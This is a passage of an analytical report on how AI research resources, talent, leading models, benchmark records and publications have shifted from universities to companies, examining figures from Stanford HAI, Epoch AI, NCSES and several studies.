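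Some professors split their time between a company and a university instead of leaving academia. Facebook promoted this arrangement as "dual affiliation", and Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018) reported that the company had hired at least a dozen AI researchers on these terms. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, spent 80% of his time at the company and the rest at New York University. Facebook said it avoided taking too many people from any one department. Benjamin Recht of Berkeley and two other computer scientists argued in an essay, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", that the arrangement harms students and holds back research.

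Professors disagree about whether joint posts are becoming rarer. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), some saw no change, while one at New York University blamed a decline on competition for talent. If joint posts are disappearing, more researchers will have to choose between a university and a company. Universities would then lose some teaching and some knowledge of how companies work, but fewer academics would work for a company they might hesitate to criticise.

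Professors who found companies do not depend on Google or OpenAI for a salary, but they may hope to sell to them or may compete with them. Either gives listeners a reason to discount what they say about those firms. The 62 founders in Gofman and Jin's sample raised $23 million on average in under two years, and larger firms bought a fifth of the companies. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, Gofman's account of the research, puts the number of professors with start-ups at close to 90, so the total depends on the version of the data.

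### Whether a few leading professors matter more than the averages

In 2013 Google bought a start-up that Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, had started from his laboratory. Hinton joined Google with two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The three had created the model that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. A count of departing professors would include at most one of the three, since the students held no faculty posts.

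Gofman and Jin try to measure such differences with citations. Between 2005 and 2011, professors who left accounted for around 5% of all citations to AI professors at their universities. By 2018 the share was almost 19%. This calculation covers only universities that lost someone, and in a small department one departure can make up a large share. In a department of seven, the average professor accounts for 14% of the citations. In the largest department in the sample, with 45 AI professors, the average is about 2%, so a loss of 19% would mean that a star or several people had left. Without knowing how many professors left and how many their departments had, it is impossible to tell from the rise how far companies were picking the most cited.

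Citations also measure past work, which remains available after its author leaves. The university loses the professor's future papers, teaching and current knowledge of the field. The start-up results do suggest that leading professors' teaching matters more than that of others, since the effect was strongest at the top ten departments and for deep learning.

Losses can also be concentrated in one place, which national averages don't show. According to Inside Higher Ed, Uber hired 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre. Gofman and Jin count 16 departures from that university in fifteen years, so their figure leaves out at least 24 of those people. A laboratory that loses 40 people at once may have to stop a line of work, while a university that loses one person can usually carry on.

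There are reasons to worry less about these departures. Cherri Pancake, a former president of the Association for Computing Machinery, told Inside Higher Ed that machine learning will probably develop as computer graphics did. Most people who work with graphics today are not specialists and rely on a small core of experts at universities and companies. CSET's *AI Faculty Shortages* attributes the shortage more to universities, which created too few teaching posts as student demand grew, and finds little evidence that departures to industry distorted the academic job market. If so, funding new posts could do more for teaching than trying to outbid companies for a few prominent researchers.

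New posts would replace a famous professor's authority more slowly than their technical expertise. Legislators and journalists cannot easily tell which of several thousand AI researchers to believe, so they tend to turn to people with prizes and well-known discoveries. When such a person joins a developer, the public loses an independent voice it already trusts, even if dozens of less famous colleagues could check the same technical claims. The loss may be temporary, since a researcher can resign and speak, as Hinton did in 2023. Researchers who resign also have recent inside knowledge that colleagues who stayed at a university never had, although it starts to go out of date once they leave.

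## Money and computing power

Companies have more money than universities, so they can outbid them for researchers and buy more computing power. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion. The industry figure is more than 200 times larger, but the two aren't directly comparable because only the industry figure is worldwide.

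### Comparing research with research

The first figure covers companies in every country, while the second covers one government, excluding its military. The $340 billion must also include much more than research. The United States is home to most of the largest AI companies, yet US companies carried out only $28.9 billion of AI research and development that year, less than a tenth of that total.

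The $28.9 billion comes from *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, a table from the yearly business survey of the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). It is a much better match for the $1.5 billion, and about 19 times as large. The same survey gives $20.6 billion for 2020, and NCSES puts the 2022 total at $37.0 billion. About 40 very large companies did nearly half of the 2022 work. FedScoop's *Federal gov spending on AI hit $3.3B in fiscal 2022* puts AI R&D for the non-defence agencies at $1.7 billion that year, so the ratio had grown to about 22.

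These ratios are rough. More than half of each company total depends on adjustments for firms that did not answer the survey. The totals also leave out most spending on data centres, because R&D expense includes the yearly depreciation of equipment but not its purchase price, as NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* explains.

However, most company R&D is product development, which made up 79% of business R&D across all fields in 2023, while basic research made up only 6%. If AI followed the same pattern, companies did about $2 billion of basic AI research in 2022, close to the entire federal non-defence budget for AI. AI may well differ, because its basic and applied work overlap so much. The federal budget also pays for some applied work. Still, part of the twentyfold gap comes from companies' spending on product development.

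The federal total depends on what agencies count as AI. NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on information technology, reports $3.1 billion for fiscal 2023. Projects mainly about AI received $1.9 billion of that, and the rest went to the AI part of work on robotics, data analysis and other subjects. NITRD calls the series non-defence, although its notes list several Defense Department offices. The companies' 2022 figure is about 12 times this broader total.

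Newer federal figures, from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), include defence and add up to $3.9 billion for fiscal 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion for 2025. About a third of the 2024 money went to the National Institutes of Health, so much of it concerned medicine rather than the most advanced models. For 2026 the president requested $2.8 billion. The council notes that actual spending tends to exceed requests, but the proposed cuts would fall heavily on universities. AI research money at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of their computer science, would drop from $890 million to $517 million.

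Reports on federal AI contracts give much larger sums. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* gives $90.7 billion for the Defense Department alone. That is the most the contracts could be worth, and they mainly buy technical and advisory services. Agencies can commit far less than a contract's potential value. In its 2024 count, Brookings found that agencies had committed $675 million under contracts with a potential value of $4.6 billion.

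Individual companies were already spending as much on AI as governments before the current boom. According to Brookings, Google spent roughly $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019, as much as all US non-defence agencies allocated to AI in 2021. The European Union allocated $1.2 billion that year.

### The size of models

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson used model size to measure the resulting gap in computing power. Among image-recognition models tested on ImageNet in 2021, those from companies had on average 29 times as many parameters as those from universities. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count was a convenient stand-in for computing power because developers published it and larger models usually took more computing power to train.

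Both reasons are weaker today. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive models. Published counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, while training compute has kept rising. Compute also depends on the amount of training data, which a parameter count doesn't include.

Model size has also become a poorer guide to ability. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI finds that the two models perform comparably on several benchmarks, and attributes this to careful pruning and selection of OLMo's training data. A university model 29 times smaller than a company's may therefore be much closer to it in ability than one would expect from the ratio, or much further behind in compute.

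### Who owns the machines

Counting hardware avoids the problem of secret parameter counts. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The total computing power of public machines grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, or more than thirtyfold over six years, but that of private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7 a year. The remaining 20% includes government laboratories, so universities own less than that.

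The dataset behind such estimates is incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, describes 500 machines built between 2019 and 2025. According to the technology website Tech Jacks Solutions, Epoch AI says in its documentation that its data on clusters cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Governments usually announce their large machines, but companies often have reasons not to, so the true private share is probably higher than 80%.

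Epoch AI's newer data track chips instead of whole clusters. By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world total had reached the equivalent of around 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, by May 2026.

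Epoch AI credits rented compute to the cloud company that provides it, so a university or AI developer that rents chips from Amazon adds to Amazon's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), released in September, addresses this by estimating how much compute five leading developers use, whoever owns it. In May, Epoch AI tentatively concluded that the frontier developers used less than half of the world's supply. Universities could in principle rent some of the rest, so their shortage of compute is largely due to a lack of money.

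### What academics can use

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compared the hardware reported in papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. Teams with a company author used hardware five times as powerful as other teams' hardware. About 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics. The number of papers behind these figures is unclear, because a chart caption gives 2,333 while the methods section describes a random sample of 519. The researchers could work out the total training compute for only 109 models.

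*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 229 first authors, most of them academics, covering 312 papers. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Depending on the year, roughly half or more of the projects used one to four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs.

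Both studies record what researchers used, which may be less than they wanted. Brookings reported that academic requests for GPUs on Canada's national computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and that in recent years the platform could fill only 20% of them.

A rough calculation shows how far such resources fall short of what is needed to train a leading model. xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 AI chips, according to Pilz and colleagues. Stanford HAI reports that leading models have trained for more than 100 days. Using all of Colossus for 100 days would take 20 million chip-days. Pilz and colleagues also find that the performance of AI supercomputers doubles every nine months, so by December 2026 a comparable run could be about five times as large, or 100 million chip-days on the same kind of chip. Dividing that figure by the number of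 chips in a cluster gives the number of days the cluster would need.

| Chips available | Run the size of 100 days on Colossus | Run five times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (median for a published foundation-model paper) | 14,000 years | 68,000 years |
| 100 (assumed university cluster) | 550 years | 2,700 years |
| 1,000 (assumed large university cluster) | 55 years | 270 years |

The table assumes that one project has the whole cluster to itself. The times are too long if developers give only part of their largest machine to a single run, and too short if the university's chips are older than those in Colossus. Even if the estimate for 100 chips is ten times too high, a current run would still take 270 years.

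### Topics that academic teams have left

Universities have responded partly by working on subjects that need less computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues counted words that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale", in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. A 10% rise in the frequency of these words went with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written by purely academic teams. The fall was larger in language subjects, at 2.18% in machine translation, 2.43% in natural language processing and 2.76% in language modelling.

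The word count is an imperfect measure of compute. The researchers drew their list of words from abstracts that introduced very large models, many of them built by companies, and it includes names such as "GPT" and "Megatron". The count may therefore reflect how company researchers write as well as the computing they do. A smaller share for purely academic teams also does not necessarily mean that fewer academics work on a subject, since the field has grown and some academics may have teamed up with companies.

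Academia's retreat is much clearer in the building of large models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one. Among notable models in the top quarter for compute when they were released, the academic share fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that leading academic papers on language processing rarely covered the engineering of large training runs, such as splitting a model across many chips or keeping training stable.

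Many academics now study models that companies have built and released. After Google published the language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or closely related models rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. This research keeps academics familiar with the technology at little cost, but companies decide which models academics can examine.

### Publishing with four chips

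Hao and colleagues give a more encouraging picture of academic research. They collected 34,828 papers that eight leading AI conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and identified 5,889 about foundation models. Their share of accepted papers grew from 2% to 35% in two years. In the full collection, which also includes some rejected and withdrawn papers, 4,851 had a senior author at a university and 1,425 at a company. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but a few projects used far more, which raised the mean to 46.

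Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in computing resources between academic and industry papers, while Besiroglu and colleagues found a fivefold gap at NeurIPS. The results may differ because the two studies classify papers differently. Besiroglu and colleagues count a paper as industry if any author works at a company. Hao and colleagues go by the senior author alone, so they may count a company's chips as academic resources when a joint paper has an academic senior author.

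The data on chips are also limited, since only about 17% of the papers gave a GPU count. Where the researchers could compare a paper with its author's survey answer, 46% of authors reported using more GPUs than the paper listed, often for unpublished experiments. The true median could well be higher than four GPUs.

More computing power seems to help a paper's reception. Papers from institutions with more of it tended to get more citations, though some highly cited papers came from institutions with little. At ICLR, the one conference in the study that publishes its rejections, rejected papers had used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but the two groups overlapped almost entirely. Well-funded institutions also have famous researchers and better connections, which would produce the same pattern.

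Universities can therefore still take part in published research on foundation models. But only 13% of the papers dealt with pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and those papers used significantly more GPUs than the rest. A count of conference papers also leaves out research that companies choose not to publish.

### Public computing programmes

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by giving researchers access to shared computers. In the United States, the budget proposed in 2023 for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was $2.6 billion over six years, according to Brookings. The hardware for Colossus alone cost $7 billion. A pilot version of NAIRR began in 2024, partly with computing donated by technology companies, so some of its users depend on the industry they might want to criticise. The White House has also proposed $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers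 at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, R&D World reports.

Europe and Britain have also built large public machines. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Isambard-AI in Bristol, part of Britain's AI Research Resource, has 5,448. Both opened in 2025. If the five largest owners hold 71% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents Stanford HAI counts worldwide, they have about 2.4 million each on average. JUPITER has about 1% of that average, and Isambard-AI about 0.2%.

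JUPITER would need a little over two years for the Colossus-sized run in the table and about 11 years for the larger one. Isambard-AI would need 10 years for the first and 50 for the second. Neither could spend that long on one model, because many research groups share them, including some that do no AI research. Public machines can support much smaller projects. The largest self-supervised model that Besiroglu and colleagues found from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model trained partly on Oak Ridge's supercomputers. It used less than 1% of the compute of the largest company model.

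Besides chips, a large cluster needs engineers who can split a training run across thousands of processors and repair it when hardware fails. Doctoral students, who usually work alone or in small teams, rarely have such colleagues. If a public programme pays for machines but not for these engineers, researchers may be unable to use the machines for large models.

China has gone further with public support. Besiroglu and colleagues note that Chinese research organisations built a notable fraction of the large models developed outside industry, and describe the funding and compute at government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as unrivalled. A state can evidently pay for large models, but the scientists who build them then depend on the state, which may not welcome warnings about its own projects.

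### Safety research on a small budget

Critics of large public computing programmes can reply that much useful safety work involves testing finished models, which takes little compute. Hao and colleagues' figures support this. Nearly half of the papers in their study concerned inference (running a trained model), and another 36% concerned adapting one. The median number of GPUs was even lower for papers on security, although that difference was not statistically significant.

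Researchers choose questions they can answer with the computing power they have, so the median of four GPUs shows that people can publish with four, but not that the most important safety questions need only four. The unmet demand in Canada suggests that many academics would do different work if they had more computing power.

Even running a very large model can take more hardware than independent researchers have. A model with one trillion parameters, stored in the common 16-bit format, takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 25 of them just to hold the model. Researchers can compress the model or use a smaller one, but they then have to show that their findings also apply to the original. They can also pay to query a company's model over the internet, which doesn't require them to have this hardware, but they then can't examine the model's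 internal computations.

Researchers may have to train a series of models, or obtain intermediate versions from a developer, to learn whether a dangerous behaviour appears only above a certain model size or which stage of training produced it. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend that public programmes prioritise interpretability, safety and security, which industry may neglect. Researchers could do a lot of this work with a few thousand public chips, provided that results from smaller models also hold for the largest ones.

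## Who builds the leading models and sets benchmark records

Few universities can afford to train a large model, so companies build most of the leading ones. The usual evidence is Stanford HAI's figure for 2025, when companies built 87 of 95 notable models (91.6%). Of the other eight, five were joint work between companies and universities, two came from other organisations, and one came from a university. But Epoch AI chose the 95 models, and its selection rules affect the percentage.

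### How a model becomes notable

Epoch AI's staff look for new models in conference papers, literature reviews, press releases and the news, and run an automated web search every week. Epoch AI has recorded 3,731 models and marks 1,128 of them as notable. Under Epoch AI's rules of June 2026, a notable model must meet at least one of these conditions:

- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- Its training cost more than $1 million, or more than 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher.
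- More than a million people use it every month.
- It was the best model in existence for some task, usually according to a recognised benchmark.
- It has comparable historical importance, or Epoch AI's staff consider it equally notable for another reason.

The conditions on cost and users favour companies, because universities rarely spend a million dollars on one training run or serve a million people. The cost threshold also rises with the industry's spending. If the most expensive model had cost $500 million, a new one would have to cost $5 million to qualify on cost. Universities can meet the citation condition, but 5,000 citations usually take years to collect.

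Academics have the best chance of having a model counted by Epoch AI if it leads on a single task. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a paper at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. But Epoch AI's staff first have to notice the model, and they follow the main company laboratories closely but cover specialised fields such as audio generation less thoroughly.

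Because a large budget is enough to make a model notable, organisations with large budgets will tend to dominate the list. The list is therefore a better guide to who can train expensive models than to who advances the field. Epoch AI records which conditions each model met, so a researcher could recalculate industry's share without the models that qualify on cost alone.

### Why the totals keep changing

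Epoch AI adds the most prominent models within days but may take months to add others. It also revises its records for earlier years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and the 2026 edition give different totals for the same years.

| Year of release | Notable models, 2025 edition | Notable models, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51 | 37 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 |
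| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |

Late additions can explain why the total for 2024 grew by 37, but not why the total for 2018 shrank by 14. A change in the inclusion rules might explain the drop. Epoch AI's 2024 *Epoch Database Guide* required only 1,000 citations and had no condition on cost. Raising the citation threshold would remove some older models, and adding a cost condition would bring in recent expensive ones. Epoch AI's changelog does not record when the rules changed, so this explanation is a guess.

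The 2025 total will probably grow too, which may lower industry's share. If Epoch AI adds 37 more models, 25 of them built by companies alone, that share will be 112 out of 132, or 85%.

Stanford HAI similarly warned that its first count for 2024, which included no academic models, did not show that none existed. Epoch AI had not yet identified any, and academic papers often take longer to gain recognition. The same edition put industry's share of notable models at 60% for 2023 and 90% for 2024, and part of that increase may reflect how early the 2024 models were counted. The longer trend is much more certain, since academia released more notable models than industry until 2014 and has not led since.

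### Joint models and repeated releases

The five joint models of 2025 are too few to change industry's share much. In the first count for 2024, companies had a part in all 61 models. They built 55 alone, five with universities and one with a government body.

These shares leave out some university work. Epoch AI counts a model with 20 company authors and eight academics as an industry model, because academics make up 29% of the authors and the threshold for a collaboration is 30%. Stanford HAI also counts models by organisation, and credits universities at least nine times for 2025, including four times for Tsinghua University and three for the University of Illinois, although only six models count as academic or joint. Either several universities worked on the same model, or some contributed to models that count as industry's.

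The top five companies built 57% of the notable models of 2025: OpenAI built 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven and xAI five. The first three alone built 44%. Each notable release counts separately, so a company that often releases new versions can raise industry's share even if no additional company has learned to build such models. Stanford HAI's chart for 2025 names 15 companies, four universities or their institutes, and one nonprofit.

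The small number of employers matters for independent warning because engineers who fall out with theirs have only a handful of other places to work on the most advanced models. Universities once offered more of an alternative. Carnegie Mellon was among the most productive, but its total since 2014 is 25 in both editions, while OpenAI's rose from 36 to 59.

### The ten biggest models

The 2023 *Science* article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson used a simpler rule and calculated industry's share of the ten models with the most parameters in each year. As a three-year average, that share rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

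This rule requires no judgement, but it selects models by size, which depends heavily on money. A small university model that beat much larger ones would not appear in the series. The 96% is therefore good evidence that universities had stopped building the largest models by 2021, but weaker evidence about who was making scientific advances.

Nobody can reliably extend the series to 2026, because several leading developers no longer publish parameter counts. Epoch AI instead identifies frontier models by training compute, which it can often estimate from the hardware or from the model's design and training data. Its most confident estimates are accurate to within a factor of three, and its speculative ones to within a factor of 30. These estimates are usually precise enough to distinguish a leading company's model from a typical university model, but not to rank the leading companies.

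### What developers have stopped disclosing

Developers now withhold more than parameter counts. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the size of the training dataset or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released only four of the 95 notable models of 2025 with open-source training code, and 80 with no training code. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had none.

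The 2025 edition reported that 60.7% of the 2024 models came without training code. The figure for 2025 models is 84.2%. This one-year rise is less certain than it looks, because Epoch AI has since added many models to the 2024 list. The change since 2020 is too large for such revisions to explain.

Training code contains the instructions for preparing the data and adjusting the model's parameters. Outsiders who have only the finished model can test what it does, but they cannot repeat the training or check the developer's account of it. If the code were published, independent experts could look for mistakes in the procedure and try parts of it on smaller models, though a university would still lack the data and chips to rebuild a leading model.

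Missing information also weakens the statistics on industry's share. Epoch AI has parameter counts for 64% of the models in its database, training compute estimates for 38% and cost estimates for only 6%. Some of these gaps exist because the models are old or obscure, not because companies kept the information secret. But when developers publish less, Epoch AI has to rely more on estimates to decide which models meet its cost criterion.

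### Who held the benchmark records

Besides model size and cost, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson looked at performance on 20 benchmarks in areas such as image recognition, machine translation, robotics and common-sense reasoning. They recorded whether the best model on each benchmark at a given time came from academia, industry or a collaboration between the two. Industry, alone or with universities, held the lead 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% from 2020 onwards.

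In an invented example, a university holds the record on a benchmark for 12 months, a joint industry-academic team for the next 15 and a company for the last nine. The company leads alone for only 25% of the 36 months. If the joint team's months count for both sectors, industry leads for 67% of the period and academia for 75%, so both could truthfully claim to have led most of the time.

The article's clearest result is therefore that academia went from leading alone 38% of the time to 9%. On the sentiment analysis benchmark, which tests whether a model can recognise a text's emotional tone, academia led 77% of the time until 2017 and never led alone from 2020. The article's text does not say how much of the 91% was joint work. MIT Sloan's summary leaves out joint work and states that leading benchmarks "come from industry 91% of the time". Readers could also take this to mean that companies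 wrote the benchmarks, which the article did not measure.

Measuring leadership by time also gives too much weight to records that last for years because nobody tries to beat them. Such a record counts for more than several records on a benchmark where teams compete every month. A tiny lead also counts as much as a large one.

### The leaders in late 2026

Some benchmarks from that study, such as ImageNet, no longer distinguish the best models from one another, because these models have reached or passed human performance on them. Comparisons now often use an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on a single scale using 59 benchmarks, 13 of which Epoch AI runs itself.

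Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied close behind. The order changes often. In November, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 models took second place on a separate index by Artificial Analysis (2026). The order also depends on the task. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored below Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

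The Arena leaderboard asks people which of two models' answers they prefer and turns their votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026, Stanford HAI found Anthropic at 1,503 points, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. Under the standard chess formula, a model with a lead of *d* points should win 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its comparisons. With a lead of 22 points, Anthropic's answer would be preferred to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. In early 2023, when OpenAI led Google by 205 points, OpenAI's answer would have been preferred about 76% of the time.

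So the lead has spread from one company to several, but not to universities. All eight developers on Stanford HAI's chart of Arena ratings are companies.

Arena ratings may overstate the quality of models from companies that make a special effort to do well. In an analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argue that developers can privately test different versions of a model. Some developers also receive more data from the platform, and training on such data improves results on similar tests. A university team with one model and little data would be at a disadvantage even if its model were equally good.

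### Open-weight models

Some strong models are open-weight, which means outsiders can download the weights and run the models on their own hardware. Developers often keep the training data and code secret.

In May 2023 the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 174 points in Arena ratings, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. The lead had shrunk to seven points (51%) by August 2024, then grown to 49 points (57%) by March 2026. Stanford HAI gives the March 2026 gap as 3.4%, but percentages of such ratings have little meaning because the scale has no natural zero.

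Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match proprietary models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The delay is longer for computer security, where a warning may be especially urgent. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model on security tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best proprietary models had six to seven months earlier. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so the delay is longer if a company has a better unreleased model.

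The leading open-weight models now come from companies too. In May 2023 the best open-weight model on Arena was Vicuna-13B, which university researchers made by further training one of Meta's models. By March 2026 it was GLM-5, from the company Z.ai. Among nonprofits, the Allen Institute for AI is the main exception. Its OLMo model matched a much larger company model on several benchmarks, but the institute made only one of the notable models of 2025. Academics who study open-weight models therefore rely on companies to keep publishing them, and a company can decide to withhold the weights of its next model.

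### Who writes the benchmarks

Universities could still write the benchmark tests even if they held none of the records. Writing a test takes much less computing power than training a leading model, and it requires knowledge of what the models can do and where they might fail. But companies' share of this work has grown too.

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025, and looked up the affiliations of the people who wrote the benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of authors from each sector, first for all the benchmarks and then for those that appeared in 2025.

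| Developers that used the benchmarks | Industry, all | Academia, all | Industry, 2025 only | Academia, 2025 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 43.9% | 39.0% | 49.3% | 33.0% |
| Western | 52.3% | 38.2% | 64.5% | 27.9% |
| Chinese | 42.6% | 42.8% | 46.2% | 45.4% |

Nonprofits supplied another 10.1% of the authors overall and governments 0.4%. More than half of the authors therefore worked outside industry, although a company could have paid for an outsider's benchmark without being listed as an affiliation. The figures also count people rather than benchmarks, so one benchmark with a hundred authors counts as much as ten with ten authors each.

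Baack and colleagues conclude that independent benchmarks are in decline, but this is hard to establish from only one year of announcements. The older benchmarks in the collection are those that developers still found useful in 2025, while the new ones include company tests that may soon disappear. If company tests generally fall out of use sooner than academic ones, industry's share would be larger among new benchmarks than among old ones in any year's data, even without any trend.

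Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the 231 benchmarks and used them to test their own models. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. Such tests made up about 29% of the benchmarks from 2025, compared with 10% of the older ones. A company may write its own test because existing ones have become too easy, but it also knows its model's strengths when it chooses the questions.

The most popular tests depend less on the developers. The most common benchmark, drawn from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. But developers decide which results to publicise, and 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements. None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias, potential harms or safety. Companies usually put such results in a model card, a more technical document that fewer people read, so they may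 still have run these tests.

Outside criticism does not seem to stop developers from citing a benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult academic questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the test came after that report. Epoch AI has also begun to review benchmarks. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart announced that it had approved one and found three flawed. It could not reach a verdict on four others because it lacked enough information.

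## Who writes the papers, and what companies no longer publish

Universities write most AI papers, although companies build most of the leading models. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share is much lower across AI publications of every kind. Stanford HAI puts it at 11.5% for 2024, compared with 68.1% for academia, 12.4% for governments and 4.6% for nonprofits.

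### Why one count gives 38% and another 11.5%

The two figures cover different venues. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 English-language publications in 2024, roughly 124,000 of them in journals. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) reports 12,026 papers at five leading conferences that year, less than 5% of the 258,000. Even if companies contributed to 38% of those papers, that would add less than two percentage points to industry's share of the total.

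How joint papers are counted probably matters more. Maganur and Kejriwal studied preprints, papers that authors post online without waiting for formal publication. Among the 28,370 AI preprints from 2025 whose authors' sectors are known, companies wrote 2,594 alone and 7,441 with universities. Industry's share is therefore 9% if only papers written entirely by companies count, 22% if each joint paper counts half for each sector, and 35% if one company author is enough. The sectors in Stanford's figures add up to 100%, so industry gets less credit for joint papers there than in the conference series.

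Many records also lack affiliations. Stanford HAI takes its data from OpenAlex and leaves out papers whose sector is unknown. The share of AI publications with no known country, based on the same affiliation records, rose from about 21% for 2023 to 39% for 2024. Some companies are especially hard to find in OpenAlex. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) added 82 OpenAI works by hand because the database had so few usable records for the company.

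These gaps make the 11.5% a poor guide to the trend. In its previous edition, Stanford HAI gave industry 7.1% and academia 84.9% for 2023, so industry seems to have gained more than four points in a year. But governments and nonprofits also more than doubled their shares. If the papers with no known country are also the ones with no known sector, the number of academic papers counted fell from about 164,000 to about 107,000, while the total number of AI publications grew by 6%. OpenAlex probably lacked affiliations for many of the newest university papers, since universities can hardly have cut their output by a third in one year.

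Industry's share also varies by country. In 2024 it was about 24% in the United States and 18% in China, according to Stanford HAI.

### How influential company papers are

Counting papers gives a minor result the same weight as the transformer. Cottier and colleagues therefore looked at citations and at which ideas developers later used. They started with 25 companies that were prominent in highly cited research or had built notable models, then dropped two that had been included because of a single outlier. The remaining 23 had 66,175 publications between 2010 and mid-2023. To avoid favouring older papers, they counted only citations from the year a paper was published and the next three years.

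Google and Microsoft had the most citations in total. Relative to the number of authors who published each year, DeepMind had more, averaging 47 citations per author, compared with 37 for the Chinese company SenseTime and 26 for Microsoft.

Cottier and colleagues then used a survey of large language models to list innovations such as the transformer and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. They traced each innovation to the paper that introduced it and checked whether the ten largest publicly documented language models used it. Those models used Google's innovations most often, and OpenAI's about a third as often. Google, OpenAI and Meta produced most of the listed innovations.

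This method probably favours companies somewhat, because companies built most of the large models and may prefer their own techniques. It also works only for published ideas and for models whose makers describe them, so it would miss any innovation that a company kept secret.

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, by Liang and colleagues (2024), compares companies with universities. According to *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), the study used hundreds of thousands of conference articles and 173 notable models. Industry teams introduced more record-setting models, and their papers were more likely to be highly cited and "disruptive", meaning that later papers tend to cite them without citing the work they built on. The study also examined self-citation, because a company whose researchers mainly cited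 one another could seem more influential than it was.

Part of industry's citation advantage may come from selection. Academics need publications for their careers, so they publish much of what they do, while companies can publish only their most impressive results. The average company paper could then attract more citations even if the average company project were no better than an academic one.

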